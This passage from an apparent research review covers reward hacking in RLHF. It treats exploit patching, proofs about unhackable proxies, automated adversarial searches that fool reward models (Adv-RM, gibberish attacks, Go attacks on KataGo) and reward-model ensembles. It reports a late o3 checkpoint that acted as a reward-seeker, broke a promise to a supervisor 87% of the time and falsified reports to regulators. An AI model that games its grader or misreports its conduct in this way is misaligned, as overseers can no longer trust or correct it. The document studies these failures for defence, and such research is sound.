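Correlation between exploits makes narrow patches less effective and broad repairs more effective. Suppose the 1,000 exploits instead belong to 100 families of ten, and all members of a family offer the same gain. The expected largest gain at the start is H(100), or 5.19. If each patch blocks a single exploit, the first nine leave the largest gain unchanged, because the policy can move to another member of the same family, its nearest unblocked strategy. The tenth removes the family and lowers the expected largest gain to 4.19. If each repair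 removes a whole family, ten repairs lower it to 2.26.

Broad repairs can also keep working as the policy gets stronger. If the stronger policy's 100,000 exploits all belong to the original 100 families, ten family-wide repairs still leave 2.26. If they belong to 10,000 families, the same ten repairs leave 6.86, and the developers are again worse off than when they began. The value of broad repairs therefore depends heavily on whether stronger policies mostly find new variants of known faults or new kinds of fault. Zhang and colleagues' correction for bold text worked as a family-wide repair, while many of Liu and colleagues' patches blocked only one member of a family. Estimating how broad repairs would fare requires counting families of exploits at several levels of policy strength, which no experiment described so far does.

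### When a proxy cannot be hacked

One might hope to patch a proxy until it is safe to optimise however hard the policy is pushed. Skalse and colleagues asked what such a proxy would have to be like. They compare policies by their value J, the total reward a policy earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward J₁ and a true reward J₂ are unhackable if there is no pair of policies π and π′ for which moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

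Their first example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot decides for each room whether to clean it, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also be harmless. A proxy that counts the rooms equally is unhackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) more than cleaning the kitchen alone.

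These small successes disappear once policies can choose at random. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives a reward of 0.5 for cleaning the attic half the time and 0 for always cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner prefers the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for any set of policies that has volume, meaning that it includes some policy and all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not help, because that set also has volume. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text of limited length fits these assumptions if the state is the text written so far.

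The theorem is strong because a policy's value is an average over its outputs. Suppose three outputs have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. It ranks every pair correctly. But a policy that always gives the middle output has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true quality of 0.5, while one that gives the best output 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time has a proxy reward and a true quality of 0.8. The reward model therefore gives the worse policy the higher reward. To avoid every such reversal, it would have to get the relative spacing of all outputs exactly right, which no realistic number of patches will achieve.

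The same example shows that a reversal can be harmless in the end, so the theorem proves less than it may seem to. A policy that maximises this faulty proxy always gives the best output. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because it counts every reversal, however small or unlikely to come up in training. They suggest that later work could ignore differences below some threshold, or weight reversals by their probability. They also prove that, for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but this result doesn't give developers a way to find one for a goal they can't write down. They conclude that preventing reward hacking means limiting the available policies or the optimisation, or using a method that doesn't optimise a reward.

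*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding definition. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the starting model, and calls one hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Small reversals no longer count, but a proxy can still be hackable when the correlation is high. In the earlier example with two common outputs and one rare exploit, proxy reward and true acceptability have a correlation of 0.82 under the starting model. The policy that maximises the proxy produces only the rare output, and true acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

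*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its feedback method produces reward functions that are not hackable in this sense, meaning that maximising them never leaves the policy worse than the reference policy. The proof does not establish how much of the possible improvement the policy achieves.

### Low average error and large losses

Developers can't observe the true reward of every policy, so in practice they judge a reward model by its average error on held-out examples. This average can be small even when the error on a rare output is large. Suppose the average absolute error is ε over outputs drawn from the starting model. An output with probability p contributes p times its own error to this average, so its error could be as large as ε/p. With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the reward model could overrate one output by 10 and be exactly right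 about everything else.

Suppose that output is worthless and all the others are equally good, with a true score of 0 for simplicity. With a penalty weight β of 1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the bad output's relative probability by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Its share of the policy's outputs rises from 0.1% to 96%, at a KL divergence of 6.4 nats. Rarer exploits add less to the average error. An output that the starting model produces once in a million draws can grow to half of the policy's outputs if the reward model overrates it by about 13.8, which adds only 0.000014 to the average error.

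Regret is the shortfall in true quality compared with the best possible policy. A low average error guarantees low regret only if no output is too rare. If the proxy's average error is ε and every output has a probability of at least p, the error on any single output is at most ε/p, and a policy that maximises the proxy has a regret of at most 2ε/p. This bound is useless for language because p is tiny. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

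This is a worst case, in which the entire error falls on a single output. A network trained on real comparisons will usually spread its errors more widely, and it will give low scores to many rare outputs because they are nonsense. But the calculation shows why developers can't tell from held-out accuracy whether they have patched enough. A rare exploit barely affects that accuracy, whether or not it has been patched.

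### What training favours

The exploits discussed so far are kinds of output that happen to score well, such as bold text. A policy can pick up the habit of producing them without representing the reward at all, and a patch that stops rewarding them removes the reason for the habit. Patching is harder if the policy is a reward-seeker, meaning that it has learned the more general strategy of working out what the grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards and producing that. After a patch, the same strategy leads it to whatever the patched grader rewards.

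Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, developed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeker and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, which described the grader as preferring one style of code and another authority as preferring the opposite style. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then measured how much the copies' behaviour differed.

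Setting two authorities against each other was necessary because, in early trials with documents about only one, models inferred that the others agreed with it, so the results did not show whom a model was trying to please. The researchers checked the final method on models they had trained to favour the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations.

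They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over every other authority grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

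In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. When the documents had described a grader that rewarded completing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When they had described a grader that rewarded honesty and leadership that wanted the task completed, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for the early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

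On the late checkpoint, a patch would look very successful to a developer, because promise-breaking fell to 9% when the model learned that the grader rewards honesty. But the improvement depends on that belief, and might vanish wherever the model thinks a different grader, or none, is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues argue more generally that training against bad behaviour leaves the underlying strategy in place if it only teaches the model what is rewarded in particular settings.

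It is unclear how common this is. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to exploit their rewards. On one coding-style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. In December, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. The o3 result also concerns reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and a policy trained only against a reward model for chat may have fewer clues about how its grader works.

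A toy model in the essay *Physics of RL* suggests one reason for such differences. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about reward on a given task, S its expected reward when it does, and L its expected reward when it relies on skills specific to that task. Its overall expected reward is

pS + (1 − p)L.

If p is a logistic function of one adjustable parameter, training raises that parameter in proportion to p(1 − p)(S − L). This quantity is tiny when reward-seeking is rare (small p), and it falls to zero if L rises to equal S. With p = 0.001, S = 0.7 and L = 0.3, it is about 0.0004, compared with 0.21 for the task-specific skill. On a single task, the specific skill therefore improves long before reward-seeking becomes common.

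If the model trains on 1,000 such tasks, and reasoning about reward transfers fully between them while specific skills don't transfer at all, the pushes towards reward-seeking add up to 0.4, while each specific skill still gets only 0.21. Varied training can therefore favour reward-seeking even in a model that starts with little of it. In *Physics of RL*, the number of tasks needed for this rises as the starting probability falls, roughly linearly on a log-log plot. The result depends on reward-seeking helping at the start and transferring at least as well as specific skills, and the essay warns against taking the details seriously.

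On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research followed with a more formal treatment, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. Broader training is a standard remedy for policies that learn narrow tricks. But if varied training favours reward-seeking, as it can in the toy model, this remedy may replace habits that a patch could remove with a strategy that adapts to the patch.

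### Learning the rule behind many patches

Developers can use patches as examples and train a model to infer what they have in common. Suppose they have corrected a reward model for favouring answers with invented studies, then invented laws, then invented towns. A reward model that learned the general rule, that answers should not describe things that don't exist, would also mark down invented court cases without a patch for them. In the harmonic-number illustration, this would turn many narrow patches into one repair that removes a family of exploits.

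For this to work, the intended rule has to be easier to learn than any wrong rule that fits the same examples. If every penalised answer contained exact dates and figures, a reward model could learn to penalise those details. To prevent that, the developers would have to think of the wrong rule first, then add true answers with the same kind of detail. The model also needs some way to apply the right rule, but the answer alone is often not enough to determine whether a study exists.

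Another wrong rule, "avoid what the developers notice", is harder to exclude. It fits every patch, because developers only patch exploits they have noticed. The rule would be of little use to a reward model that only scores text, but a policy could learn it, especially if the policy is a reward-seeker.

Arbital's article on unblocked strategies gives a reason to doubt that examples can convey the intended rule. It argues that the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated, and that people underestimate how much information a simple word like "poisonous" carries. A few examples of bad outputs would leave most of the intended boundary undetermined. This is less of a problem for a reward model built from a language model, which has already learned to use such words from a vast amount of text. The patches only need to point to a concept it already has, though the model may still misapply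 that concept to the unusual outputs that strong optimisation finds.

The evidence on generalisation is mixed. OffsetBias, the reward model fine-tuned against several known biases, did not learn to ignore style in general, and its preference for lists grew. Training policies directly has produced more encouraging results. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and similar traits, in areas such as health, science and education. According to OpenAI, behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

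Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with only 100 training steps. The effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve. Both projects taught broad traits through deliberately varied examples, whereas a developer's patches cover whichever exploits happen to be found. A rule learned from patches would also have to hold for exploits that only a stronger policy can produce, and success in a new subject area is weaker evidence that it would.

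## Searching for exploits automatically and training against them

Developers who patch by hand have to wait for a policy to find an exploit and then notice it themselves. Adversarial training automates the search. A separate policy, the attacker, looks for outputs that the reward model overrates, and developers add these to the reward model's training data before they train the policy that people will use. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Adv-RM.

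### How Adv-RM finds exploits

A high score alone does not identify an exploit, because good outputs score highly too. Human judges could tell the two apart, but the search is meant to do without them. Adv-RM uses a second reward model instead. Let r₁ be the score from the reward model under attack (the target) and r₂ the score from the second one, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker starts as an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

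r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x)

r₁(x, y) − C, otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the average score the target gives to the starting model's answers to prompt x. The constant C is large enough that an output below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The attacker must therefore keep the target's score above T(x) while making the second score as low as possible.

The weight λ matters because two reward models can disagree about a good output. Suppose the target model scores output A at 5 and output B at 1, while the second model scores them at 1 and −3. The gap between the models is 4 for both outputs, but A is probably good, since both models score it above average. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 5 − 10 × 1 = −5 for A and 1 − 10 × (−3) = 31 for B, so the attacker learns to produce outputs like B. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12.

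A filter then keeps an output only if it passes the threshold and its r₁ − λr₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's outputs. If r₁ − λr₂ is normally distributed across the starting model's outputs, about one in 40 of them would pass the second test.

Bukharin and colleagues tested each part of the design in a simulation with a gold reward model. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored the output above average and the gold reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two models, and 0% without the threshold.

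The same simulation shows why the method looks for extreme disagreement. Disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with gold reward among ordinary outputs (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's outputs (−0.70). Large disagreement is therefore a good way to find bad outputs, but Bukharin and colleagues doubt that disagreement works well as a penalty on every output during policy training.

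### Exploits in leading reward models

The researchers then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people compared pairs of outputs, 50 for each method, without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the reward model under attack gave the higher score to the output that people judged worse. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies on that model's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

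| Reward model | Adv-RM success | Ordinary overoptimised policy | Example of an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | Leaving out all punctuation |

Exploits found in one reward model were of little use against the others. The researchers saw some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that two equally accurate reward models had different faults. Developers therefore have to repeat the search for each new reward model and can't just reuse one set of bad examples.

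Language models were unreliable judges of these attacks. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the exploits may fool the judge models as well as the reward model.

### Retraining on the results

Adv-RM turns an exploit into a training example by pairing it with an answer from the starting model that the target reward model scores above the starting model's average score. It labels the ordinary answer as preferred and the exploit as rejected. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. Nobody has to label the pairs by hand, but some labels will be wrong. In the attack on the largest Nemotron model, people did not confirm the labels on about a fifth of the pairs, judging either that the two outputs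 were about equally good or that the supposed exploit was better.

Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's outputs are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever gets the highest reward, so once an attacker finds that gibberish works, most of its next thousand outputs will also be gibberish. These outputs teach the reward model little new and take up a growing share of the data that should teach it what a good answer looks like. The researchers did not test this explanation by collecting a more varied set.

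*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also combined several kinds of adversarial training at medium and high strength, and found that higher strength was not always better. Policies trained against the resulting reward models stayed closer to the starting model, and a language-model judge preferred them to policies trained against the original reward model. But the judge showed no significant preference between the medium-strength and high-strength policies, and the high-strength reward model predicted held-out comparisons less well than one with no adversarial training.

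One way to avoid overfitting is not to retrain at all. A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of internal features, h, by a list of weights, w, to get the score. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of matched good and exploitative answers to find the directions in which h moves when an answer contains an exploit, then removes the part of w that lies along them. For a single direction v of length 1, the new weights are

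w′ = w − (w · v) v,

and moving h along v no longer changes the score. Across eight reward models, this gave more robustness than fine-tuning and preserved general accuracy. The benchmark for these tests has 1,203 pairs covering 13 known patterns of exploitation. The edit can remove only directions for which someone has examples, so it could replace the retraining step but not the search.

In Bukharin and colleagues' main test with real preference data, policies trained against the Adv-RM reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. In the simulation, the highest gold reward rose only slightly. Most of the benefit came from a much smaller decline afterward, which helps developers who cannot tell exactly when to stop training. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so developers could not have seen the difference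 from that benchmark.

The whole Adv-RM procedure took 672 GPU-hours. Ordinary RLHF took 224, with 32 for training the reward model and 192 for training the policy. Each round of Adv-RM trains one attacker policy and one new reward model, so it uses as many GPU-hours as a full run of ordinary RLHF. The search for exploits takes six-sevenths of those hours.

### What a failed attack means

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeded and a further round brought little gain. By then, the reward model may have had few exploits left that the attack could find, but the attack's failure does not rule out others.

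Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses exploits of faults that both reward models share. With λ = 10, an output that both models score 3 gives the attacker a reward of −27, however bad the output is, so training steers the attacker away from it. Such exploits could be common, because reward models are often trained on similar data with the same kinds of labelling mistakes.

The attacker's starting point also limits the search. Adv-RM's attacker begins as a chat model and mostly stays near readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used a search that can leave natural language entirely, and 97.6% to 100% of its outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answers on a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Random token strings never did, so finding these exploits takes optimisation. The study did not attack a reward model trained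 with Adv-RM, and a policy with a strong KL penalty might never produce such text. Still, the results show that how robust a reward model appears depends on the attacker and its search method.

Other methods are designed to work without the second reward model. In mathematics, it may be possible to check whether a step is correct. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to introduce errors into correct reasoning steps, while the reward model learns to detect them. The rewards for both depend on whether the altered step is valid, so a fault shared by two reward models cannot hide an error. No such check exists for the quality of advice or a story.

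*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a policy called the Hacker against a detector called the Auditor. If A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an output is genuinely good, the Hacker maximises the average of

r + λ log A,

minus a KL penalty. An output that the Auditor considers 99% likely to be genuine loses almost nothing, while one it considers 1% likely to be genuine loses 4.6λ. The Hacker therefore looks for exploits that the Auditor misses. However, nothing in this objective requires the output to be bad. The Hacker can earn just as much by writing a good answer, and something else has to establish which of its successes are exploits.

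*ARES* (2026) applies the same cycle to safety. It adapts its attacks as it goes and turns the failures into preference pairs. It then retrains the reward model on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons before repairing the policy. Its tests include harmless prompts to check that the repaired policy has not started refusing too much.

### Game-playing agents that trained against their attackers

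Games offer a cleaner test of adversarial training, because the rules determine who won. Researchers can train an agent against an attacker, then train a new attacker against the improved agent and count the new attacker's wins.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) searched for exploits automatically in a game between two simulated humanoid robots. A runner wins by crossing a line, and a blocker wins by stopping it. They trained a new blocker against a fixed runner, using less than 3% as many steps as it took to train the runner. This blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner fall over without any contact, and it won about 87% of games, while a normal blocker won about half. A runner that could not see the blocker's position beat this blocker 99% of the time.

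Training the runner further against this blocker reduced the blocker's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, by lying where the runner would trip over it. They found this partly encouraging because the runner no longer fell over merely at the sight of its opponent. But a runner trained only against the adversarial blocker forgot how to play against a normal one, and mixing in normal games only partly prevented this.

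*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs, two of them in KataGo, the strongest open-source program. KataGo plays far better than any human, yet an earlier attacker had beaten it in 97% of games. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until the attacker captured it. Human beginners can easily learn to defend against this.

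KataGo's developer had already added hand-written examples of the attack to a small share of its training games. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other, and built a new program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. "Visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move, and KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits.

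| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Variant of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
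| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network | Variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Nearly all the other successful attacks were variants of the original ring attack, with differences that a human player would hardly notice. After nine rounds, the defended program beat every earlier attacker, but it had not learned the general idea that ring-shaped groups can be captured.

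The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won often at 512 visits and rarely at 4,096. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the first attacker in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But the separately trained attacker still took less than 5% as much computation to train as the program it beat.

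Over the nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck and suggest that a faster search that produces many more kinds of attack might eventually lead to a robust program. Adv-RM has a similar but smaller imbalance, using 192 GPU-hours for an attacker and 32 for a new reward model.

### How far the comparison carries to reward models

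Much like these attackers, a policy in RLHF trains against a fixed opponent, the reward model, whose responses it can observe any number of times. The Go results are therefore a reason for caution about Adv-RM's stopping rule. KataGo had also stopped losing to the attacks in its training data, but new attackers still beat it.

A reward model's task is easier than a Go program's for two reasons. An attacker in Go earns reward only by winning, which pushes it to look for weaknesses, whereas a policy can also raise its score by writing better answers. Developers can also limit the policy's search by stopping training early or using a KL penalty. The reward model only has to withstand as much searching as the policy does, so two to three times as many useful training steps is a real gain even if a determined attacker could still break the reward model.

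Reward models are also harder to defend than Go programs such as KataGo for other reasons. Go has a limited number of legal moves and an exact result, so every loss gives the defender a correctly labelled example. An attacker on a reward model can write any text, and the label on each exploit is only an estimate. Searching for longer before a move can also help KataGo resist attacks, while an ordinary reward model computes one score and has no comparable way to use extra computation to check it.

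*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. The policy wrote replies for a mental-health counsellor, and the reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. During the policy's training, a language model read samples of its replies and described bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It found 20, including asking several questions at once and giving unrequested lectures on psychology.

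The researchers then built about 15,000 new comparisons. In each, the preferred reply had none of the 20 habits and scored highly on the original reward model, while the rejected reply had at least one habit. They added these comparisons to the original data and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, at 78.6%. When they trained a policy against it, the policy's results on a separate counselling benchmark again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising.

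This time the language model listed 15 bad habits, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20. But both lists include asking several questions at once, repeating the client's words before a question, and offering a menu of possible answers. One new habit was replying with only a word or two, such as "Night." This may be an overcorrection, since many of the original habits had made replies too long. The retraining seems to have left some known exploits in place and introduced others.

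This experiment covered one task and retrained one reward model. Its examples came from ordinary policy training, so a dedicated attacker might have supplied better ones. The result still matches the pattern in Go, and the retraining added 15 times as many examples as Adv-RM did and covered a more varied set of faults.

### Broad training without a search

Each search finds only some exploits, so it would help to remove many at once without finding them first. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) attempts this by mixing answers from different prompts. A reward model that favours lists whatever the question will favour a list that answers the wrong question. Training on such mismatched answers can correct this without anyone identifying lists as the problem.

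For each prompt, the method takes the two original answers and four answers to other prompts. It labels each original answer as better than each of the other four, which gives eight new comparisons, and labels each pair among those four as a tie, which gives six more. An answer that won on its own prompt because it was long or well formatted now loses or ties on other prompts, so these features no longer predict the winner as well.

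Most of the new comparisons are too easy to teach the reward model anything. Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran an existing reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million examples. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat (from 51.5% to 65.6%), but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Policies trained with the new reward model wrote answers that were 29% shorter on average, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33% to 52%.

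The researchers also planted an exploit by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. Best-of-n selection then favoured answers with this opening, but much less when the reward model had trained on the mixed-up comparisons.

The method can only correct preferences that ignore the prompt. An answer that invents a study about the user's question is still on topic, so it is rightly preferred to an answer to some other question, and the comparison doesn't train the reward model to penalize the invention. The original comparisons also stay in the data with their labels unchanged, including any in which people chose an answer for its length. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, the method was a strong competitor to Adv-RM, though policy training was less stable. The two could be combined, using this method to remove general biases with little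 effort and Adv-RM to search for the specific faults that remain.

*reWordBench* (2025) instead lists the changes in advance. It applies small edits, such as paraphrases, that should not affect which answer is better, and checks whether the reward model still chooses correctly. All the top models it tested on RewardBench were brittle. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) explains that the edits fall into three families, one of which targets code, mathematics and safety prompts. Adding a regularisation term to training made reward models more consistent under these edits, and policies trained with these reward models produced better outputs according to automatic judges.

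Testing a fixed list of edits takes little compute and gives results that researchers can compare across reward models, whereas each Adv-RM attack requires training a new policy. But *reWordBench* acknowledges that there are always more kinds of edit to try. Its edits also start from existing answers, while a policy under strong optimisation can produce outputs unlike any of those answers.

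## Combining several reward models

An ensemble relies on its reward models having different faults, and does not try to repair those faults as adversarial training does. Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between two reward models to find exploits. An ensemble can also use disagreement during policy training, to withhold reward from outputs that only some of its models score highly.

### Why separately trained models disagree

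The comparisons used to train a reward model mostly determine its scores for outputs like the ones people compared. Suppose longer answers in the training data usually contain more detail. One reward model may learn to reward length and another to reward detail, and both will predict held-out choices equally well. But they will disagree about a long answer that repeats itself. Which rule a model learns can depend on chance, because each training run starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order.

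Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this effect in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned every copy five times on the same data, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 40% of the time if they did not.

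The researchers also used one reward model to select the best of 64 summaries, then scored that summary with the others. It scored 2.21 points higher than a random summary on the model that selected it. The gain was 89% as large on models from the same pretraining run and 76% as large on models from other runs, so part of the apparent improvement was specific to the selecting model. Disagreement among the reward models also grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, so it was largest where reward models are least reliable.

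### Ways of combining the scores

Let r₁, …, rₖ be the scores that k reward models give to the same output. The three usual rules are:

mean: m = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

minimum: min(r₁, …, rₖ)

mean minus spread: m − λs

Here s measures how spread out the scores are, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste and colleagues, sets s to the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Eisenstein and colleagues use the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and set λ = 1.

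Scores from different reward models can be compared only if they share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not set. If one member scored every answer 10 points lower than the others did, its score would always be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on (r(A) + r(B))² for each training pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

In the following example, three reward models score an ordinary answer and two exploits. One model scores the first exploit too high, and all three score the second too high.

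| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Exploit of one model | 4.0, 0.5, 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Exploit of all three | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 | 2.84 |

The first model scores the exploit 4.0 and the ordinary answer 1.2, so a policy trained on that model alone would strongly prefer the exploit. Averaging the three models' scores cuts the exploit's lead from 2.8 to 0.5, but the exploit still ranks first because one large error can outweigh two sensible scores. Taking the minimum score or applying either spread penalty ranks the ordinary answer first.

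No rule for combining the scores helps with the exploit that all three models overrate. Its scores are exactly as close together as those for the ordinary answer, so the spread can't be used to detect it, and even the lowest score is too high.

The benefit of an ensemble depends on how often its models make the same mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 possible exploits and each has a 30% chance of fooling any given model. About 300 will fool a single model. If the models' errors are independent, only about two will fool all five models in an ensemble (1,000 × 0.3⁵ = 2.4). But if 50 of the exploits work because of something all the models learned from the same data, those 50 will fool the whole ensemble, however many models it has.

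### Coste and colleagues' simulation

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation in RLHF. They adapted Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm as the gold standard. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The policy's starting model generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one.

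Human labellers often disagree, so the researchers also made a version of the data in which they flipped 25% of the labels at random. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples.

For best-of-n, the researchers drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The researchers saw no overoptimisation with the minimum or the variance penalty, but the plain mean did overoptimise with noisy labels, as the example above would suggest.

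Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. In this experiment, the ensemble's main practical benefit was that it allowed a much weaker KL penalty.

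The variance among the members' scores during PPO helps explain the results. It started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones. It grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when the policy trained with a variance penalty. The larger growth suggests that the policy trained on the mean was finding outputs that some members overrated.

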